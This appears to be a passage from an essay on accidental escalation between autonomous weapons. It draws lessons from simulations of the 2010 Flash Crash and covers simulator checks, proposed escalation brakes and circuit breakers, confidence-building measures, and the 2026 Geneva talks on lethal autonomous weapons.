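No one can compare a simulated flash war with a real one, but researchers can compare simulated market crashes with the Flash Crash. Several groups have used *agent-based models*, in which many simulated traders follow simple rules and their orders set the price. *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) describes an early one, in which traders had no strategy and differed in the speed and placement of their orders. The model reproduced only the rough shape of the crash, according to *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis* (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2024).

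Gao and colleagues built a more detailed model, with five kinds of trader and time steps of a tenth of a second. They fitted seven of its settings to statistics of that morning's trading, such as how much prices varied and how often extreme changes occurred. Then they added a seller that followed the mutual fund's 9% rule. The simulated price fell by about 7% from 2:30 p.m., much as the real one did. Buy orders almost vanished during the steepest part of the fall, and the price then recovered.

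Much of this success, however, depended on information from the crash itself. Gao and colleagues tuned the seller's settings, the amount that *market makers* (traders who continually offer to both buy and sell) would hold, and how often slower traders acted. Their seller had 120,000 contracts to sell, while the real fund had 75,000. The slower traders bought when the price fell below a "fundamental value", which Gao and colleagues calculated by smoothing the actual prices from the whole day, so the simulation's inputs included some information about the recovery.

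The model also assumes part of the explanation. Once a simulated market maker holds too many contracts, it stops offering to buy and starts dumping them. This follows the regulators' account, but Kirilenko and colleagues doubted that fast traders changed their behavior during the crash. Because the change is written into the simulation's rules, the results can show that the official explanation is possible but not that it is correct.

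Other models have a similar problem. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) concluded that fast traders play a fundamental role in causing flash crashes. *The Problem of Calibrating an Agent-Based Model of High-Frequency Trading* (Platt and Gebbie, 2016) tried to fit the same model to trading in a South African stock. The model reproduced well-known statistical patterns in prices, but the data were not enough to determine the number of fast traders, which the earlier conclusion depends on.

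*Can Agent-Based Models Probe Market Microstructure?* (2016) reports a related problem in a second model. Repeating the fitting 20 times produced different settings that matched the data about equally well. The paper acknowledges that the fitting method may be at fault. But if many settings reproduce ordinary trading, a good match to ordinary trading doesn't show which of them would hold in a crash. *Post Flash Crash Recovery* (Veryzhenko and Oriol, 2016) also points out that models of the flash crash have led to different conclusions about its cause.

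Researchers built all the models of the 2010 crash after it happened, so no one could have used them to warn of it. A fair test of the approach would require fixing every setting using data from before 2:30 p.m., trying a range of plausible sellers, and repeating this for days without a crash. The fit to morning trading is a step in that direction, but Gao and colleagues don't report what their model would have produced without the later tuning.

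A model might still have supported a more modest warning. Simulating a large seller with no price limit could have shown that such a seller might exhaust the buyers. Gao and colleagues also found that the crash shrank to a small shock when the slower traders could act as often as the market makers. An exchange could act on findings like these, even though they don't give the date or probability of a crash. Similarly, North could learn from a simulation that its radar rule is dangerous against any boat that fires on radars.

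### Checking a spiral before believing it

The cheapest check is to shrink the simulator's time step. During a step of $h$ seconds, both boats act on the situation at its start, which adds a hidden delay. In Richardson's equations for two identical sides, a basic simulator multiplies the gap between their activity at every step by

$$1 - h(a+k).$$

With $a = 1$ and $k = 0.9$, as before, each half-second step multiplies the gap by 0.05, so the gap closes almost at once. Each 1.2-second step multiplies it by −1.28. The boats then alternate in being the more active one, and the gap grows nearly twelvefold in 12 seconds, although the equations are stable. If a spiral disappears with smaller steps, the step size probably caused it. This test requires leaving the boats' own timing unchanged, because if North's software really decides only every half second, that delay also exists at sea.

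Rerunning an encounter with more decimal digits tests for rounding errors. *Dynamical instability in combat models* lists these errors among the causes of instability. In a version of RAND's battle without withdrawals, Vinyard found that ordinary 17-digit arithmetic gave a force ratio of 2.84 after 3,278 steps, instead of the accurate 3.84. Each additional digit delayed such an error by about 224 steps. The overall pattern of the battle stayed the same, so statistics from many runs can be sound even when no single run is exact. North's boat makes only 600 decisions in five minutes, so rounding is a smaller concern there unless errors grow much faster in the boats' simulator.

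These two checks can rule out numerical errors, but not a flaw like the jumping boat, which might appear at any step size. To find that flaw, the tester has to replay the encounter and ask what would physically cause each link in the chain of events. Nothing physical could make a boat jump 15 meters in half a second or make a swarm retreat from a destroyed drone. Changing an input that should affect the outcome, as Walton and colleagues did with weapon range, can expose a flaw that looks plausible in a single replay. Tracing the chain this way can rule out one with an impossible link, but it can't show that the simulator has the strength or timing of each link right.

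A second simulator, written by another team, can expose flaws specific to the first, and the tester doesn't have to repeat the whole search in it. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) describes a method that first finds failures in a simple simulator, then uses each as an example from which a neural network learns to cause a failure in a detailed one. In several case studies, this took far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from scratch. The tester should then check that the new failure has the same cause as the old one, because the network may have found a different way to produce the same outcome. The two simulators can also share a mistake, such as the same wrong assumption about when South fires.

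North could begin trials with real equipment by connecting its boat's computer to simulated sensors, which would reveal errors in the simulated version of its software. It could then send two real boats to sea without live ammunition, one of them following South's supposed rules. This would test the radar, the cameras, the delays and the effect of waves. If the simulator predicts gunfire in half of the encounters from a certain starting position, ten trials without a simulated shot would be strong evidence against it, since there would be only a 1 in 1,024 chance of that result if the prediction were right. Gunfire predicted in one encounter in 100,000 would take too many trials to test, so the trials should begin from the dangerous conditions that the search found.

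A live trial at sea still uses a stand-in for South's boat, so it can rule out many errors about North's boat but can't confirm that South's would fire. Walton and colleagues make a similar point about losses. If experimenters fly real drones but let a computer decide at random which ones count as destroyed, the experiment tests how the drones fly, but the losses still come from the same assumption as in the simulation. Experimenters also can't realistically fly more than 2,000 drones to repeat the largest case.

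### Spirals that the simulator leaves out

All of these checks start with a spiral that the search has found, so they can't reveal a real one that the simulator can't represent. For example, Gao and colleagues' model contains a single market and publishes every trade to all traders within a tenth of a second, so it can't produce a breakdown between markets or a 90-second delay in trade reports. Both feature in rival explanations of how the real crash began or ended, so the model's close match to the price is no evidence against those explanations.

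Simulations also often leave out memory. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulated about an hour and a half of trading in steps of a twentieth of a second, with a seller based on the one in the 2010 flash crash. Prices crashed and recovered, but the long unsettled period that followed the real crash did not appear, because the simulated traders had no lasting reaction to it. A simulator that resets the boats after each encounter would miss lasting reactions too. If a near miss on Monday led South to lower its firing threshold on Tuesday, a search of single encounters could not find the fight that resulted.

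Nobody can tell from the simulator alone which of its omissions are harmless. Leaving out the radio link that puts all 20 of North's boats on alert would make a spreading fight look like an exchange between two boats. Leaving out fishing boats would remove every encounter in which one of them confuses both sides. Adding detail helps only if somebody thinks of the right detail, and every addition can introduce new flaws.

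Testers can look for such gaps by trying to reproduce real incidents. In the Iraq War case, an American pilot fired on an American radar. Many simulators could represent the radar, the aircraft and the missile. But if a simulator doesn't allow forces on the same side to mistake each other for enemies, no search could find that incident.

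## Brakes and agreements that such findings could test

If a simulated spiral survives these checks, North's engineers can change their own boat but not South's. They could remove the rule that started the fight, for example by keeping the fire-control radar off whenever another vessel blocks the way, but this might not prevent any similar spirals that the search missed. A *brake* is a broader change that makes the boat harder to draw into any escalation. No navy appears to have published a test of such brakes against an opposing automatic weapon, so the examples below use the simple models of the two boats.

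### Brakes that North can fit alone

The first brake is a lower gain. As before, correcting the overreading in North's boat brings its effective gain down from 1.08 to 0.9. If the engineers can't correct it, they can get the same result by cutting the gain itself from 0.9 to 0.75. The round-trip gain then depends on South:

| South's effective gain | Round trip with North at 1.08 | Round trip with North at 0.9 |
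|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97, fades | 0.81, fades |
| 1.08 | 1.17, grows | 0.97, fades |
| 1.2 | 1.30, grows | 1.08, grows |

The brake stabilizes the loop against any South below about 1.11. Above that, activity still grows, but more slowly than it would without the brake. Against a South at 1.2, activity takes 30 seconds rather than 9 to grow tenfold, which gives a supervisor 21 more seconds.

A lower gain can also keep both boats below a firing threshold. In the earlier example of two suspicious boats with gains of 0.9, both were heading for an activity of 10 and would have fired at 8. If North alone cuts its gain to 0.8, the boats settle at about 6.4 and 6.8. However, North's boat then prepares more slowly for a real attack, and South could push forward in small steps, knowing that North will always answer with a little less than it receives.

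A forced pause makes North's boat hold its current level for a fixed time before it moves up another level, so South has nothing new to react to. If North holds at 5 and South has a gain of 1.2, South rises to 6 and stops there. But the growth resumes after the pause unless a supervisor has changed something. North's boat must also take a fresh reading when the pause ends, because acting on the old one would add the kind of delay that makes Richardson's equations unstable.

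In the original encounter, a 20-second pause before North switches on its radar would let the three-mile gap between the boats shrink by only about a third of a mile. But a missile flying at 540 knots would cover all three miles in that time, so North would need to exempt the guns that shoot down incoming missiles from the pause. South could still provoke a pause with a feint and use the 20 seconds to get into a better firing position.

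North could instead cap the number of shots its boat may fire without human approval. A December 2025 draft by government experts in Geneva, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a similar limit, on how many engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. In the gain model, a ceiling $c$ on North's activity gives

$$x_{t+1} = \min(G_N m_N\, y_t,\; c),$$

so South's activity can't settle above $c$ times its own effective gain. Unlike a lower gain, the ceiling stops unlimited growth whatever South's gain is. It doesn't prevent the first exchange of fire, though, and 20 boats with two free shots each can still fire 40. South could send cheap decoys to use up the free shots and then jam the radio link so that no approval arrives.

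The last brake automatically returns the boat to a lower alert level. In the earlier ratchet example, the spiral ends if North alone drops the rule that limits how fast its activity can fall. South's activity then falls by the 5% per step that its own rule allows and halves in about seven seconds. However, an opponent could wait to attack until North's boat has stood down. Sacks describes a Chinese concept called "latent warfare", in which autonomous weapons wait at important locations until someone activates them for an attack. If an opponent may have such weapons, an hour without activity is poor evidence that the boat can safely lower its alert level.

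To judge any of these brakes, testers would need to run one search for spirals that still occur and another that trains an opponent to beat the braked boat. Suppose a pause prevents nine spirals per million encounters but raises the chance of losing the boat in a real attack from 40% to 70%. If a spiral is as bad as losing the boat, the pause is worthwhile only if fewer than about 1 in 33,000 encounters is a real attack. If a spiral is ten times as bad, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. A navy might therefore accept the pause on routine patrols but want to remove it in a crisis, when misreadings may also be more likely.

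### Circuit breakers without an exchange

After the stock market crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange introduced *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when a major index moves too fast. Markets added breakers for individual stocks after the Flash Crash. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes something similar for weapons. Its contributors are Kyle Brown, an American infantry commander; Julian Gould, a mathematician; and Jesse Hamilton, a former soldier and bond trader.

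One proposal would start with an "escalation metric" that combines measures such as growth in the number of combatants, the opening of new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain a breaker that uses this metric. If fighting grew too quickly, the breakers would pause or scale back offensive action on all sides, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. Brown, Gould and Hamilton doubt that human oversight is enough without a way to stop every side, because oversight alone may only delay escalation.

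Like Scharre, they acknowledge that war has no central authority to call a halt. The treaty would put a copy of the breaker in each weapon instead, but each copy would have to rely on its own side's sensors. Suppose that each side's system has a 95% chance of recognizing that the metric has crossed the line, and that their errors are independent. The chance that only one side stops is then

$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095,$$

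or nearly one in ten. In those cases, the side that obeyed the treaty holds its fire while the other keeps shooting.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton also concede that an aggressor could stay just below the trigger and that defenders might suffer tactical defeats. They suggest designing the metric to recognize subtler aggression and allowing proportionate defense. But every exception for defense brings back part of the problem, since both boats believed they were defending themselves. Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent for international cooperation, but software is harder to inspect than a chemical stockpile because a navy could replace it as soon as the inspectors left.

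The proposed metric would also react too late to prevent the encounter between North and South, because no extra forces join and no new front opens before the first shot. A breaker might still stop the fighting from spreading to the other 38 boats on the line. Brown, Gould and Hamilton want the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and use the simulations to test breakers. An automated search would suit that work. It could look for encounters in which only one side stops, or for an aggressor that gains the most without triggering the breaker. No state appears to have adopted the proposal.

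### Rules of behavior and signals

Agreements between rivals can change both sides of the interaction. Diplomats call many of these agreements *confidence-building measures*. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) describes such measures as flexible tools for reducing mistrust or preventing escalation. They can include verification, limits on military activity and exchanges of information. The report, from the UN's disarmament research institute, maps the risks of AI as groundwork for such measures but doesn't propose specific ones.

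The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It regulated how crews behaved but did not limit the size of the fleets. For example, it barred ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. The two navies also met regularly to discuss incidents. In 2014 Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China, approved a nonbinding code that also advises against aiming fire-control radars at vessels they meet. South's boat would not have fired if North's boat had followed that advice.

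In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft, but no states appear to have concluded one. Its wording would have to be more exact than that of an agreement for crews, because a captain can judge what "well clear" means but software needs a number. A search could compare a minimum distance of half a mile with one of two miles, first with both boats obeying it and then with only one. The search might also show that a precise limit invites abuse, since South could keep its boat just outside that distance all day.

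Machines could also send each other signals, such as "blocking, not attacking". Civilian ships already broadcast their identity, position and speed in a form computers can read. Sacks expects signaling to become more complicated once autonomous weapons have to interpret each other's messages, and calls for more research but doesn't design a signal. No rival navies appear to have agreed on such a signal for their weapons.

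An attacker could also send the signal to deceive North. Suppose that one blocking maneuver in 100 is the start of an attack, and that boats that are not attacking always send the signal. If attackers always send it too, the chance of an attack after North receives it is still 1%. If attackers send it only half the time, receiving it lowers the chance to about 0.5%.

A missing signal changes the estimate much more. If 2% of signals get lost, silence raises the estimated chance of an attack to about 20%. A faulty transmitter or a third party's jammer could therefore make a harmless boat look dangerous. Testers should include lost and forged signals in the search. A visible action, such as turning the gun away from the other boat, would be harder to fake than a radio message.

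### Telling the other side how a weapon will respond

Governments could also exchange a little information about how their weapons respond. Sacks recommends developing autonomous weapons with less secrecy and letting an adversary observe tests once a weapon behaves predictably. A large demonstration might add to deterrence, because the adversary may suspect that the other side is hiding something better. But the adversary can also study what it sees and develop countermeasures.

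The two sides could exchange useful information without sharing any software. In the earlier example, North still had 625 possible versions of South's rulebook to consider. If South revealed how it responds to a fire-control radar, 125 would remain, and North would know the response that matters most in this encounter. The search that compares two theories about South could help North choose what to ask for.

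Even one answer can give the other side an advantage. If South promised not to fire during the first ten seconds of a radar lock, North could use nine of them to prepare a shot. South's software might also not behave as South promised. Sacks considers a "tripwire bluff", in which a state convinces its rival that a weapon will react predictably although tests haven't shown that it will. The arrangement is stable only until the rival begins to doubt the claim, because the rival then has a reason to test the weapon by escalating.

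No state appears to exchange information this detailed. The Pentagon's public directive leaves such responses to the rules of engagement. At talks on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Turkey said that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. States could make a promise about radar locks without sharing either.

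### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Those talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. On November 21, 2026, its members ended a week-long conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating such rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement.

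The interaction between opposing weapons does not appear to be a separate item in this work. A group of government experts adopted elements for a possible agreement on September 4, and its chair summarized them the following week in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The summary covers a description of the weapons, the law of armed conflict, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility. The GGE on LAWS draft from the previous December also contains nothing on how two sides' weapons might react to each other.

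The experts' description of an autonomous weapon also applies to one side at a time. Legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can find and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Sari points out that this could include a changing network of sensors and weapons. The description would have to be stretched to include the loop that two enemies' weapons form by reacting to each other.

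Several of the elements could still be relevant to a flash war. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments". A government could reasonably argue that a realistic environment includes the other side's automatic weapons. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. That would protect civilians, but North's and South's boats would remain lawful targets for each other. Turkey understands the text to allow autonomous self-protection within limits that a person authorized beforehand, and both boats fired under that kind of authorization.

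The talks also center on the law of armed conflict, while the encounter between North and South begins in peacetime. Governments could extend the work due by 2028 to cover the period before the first shot, but only with every member's consent. Two navies that expect to meet could agree on a rule about fire-control radars between themselves.
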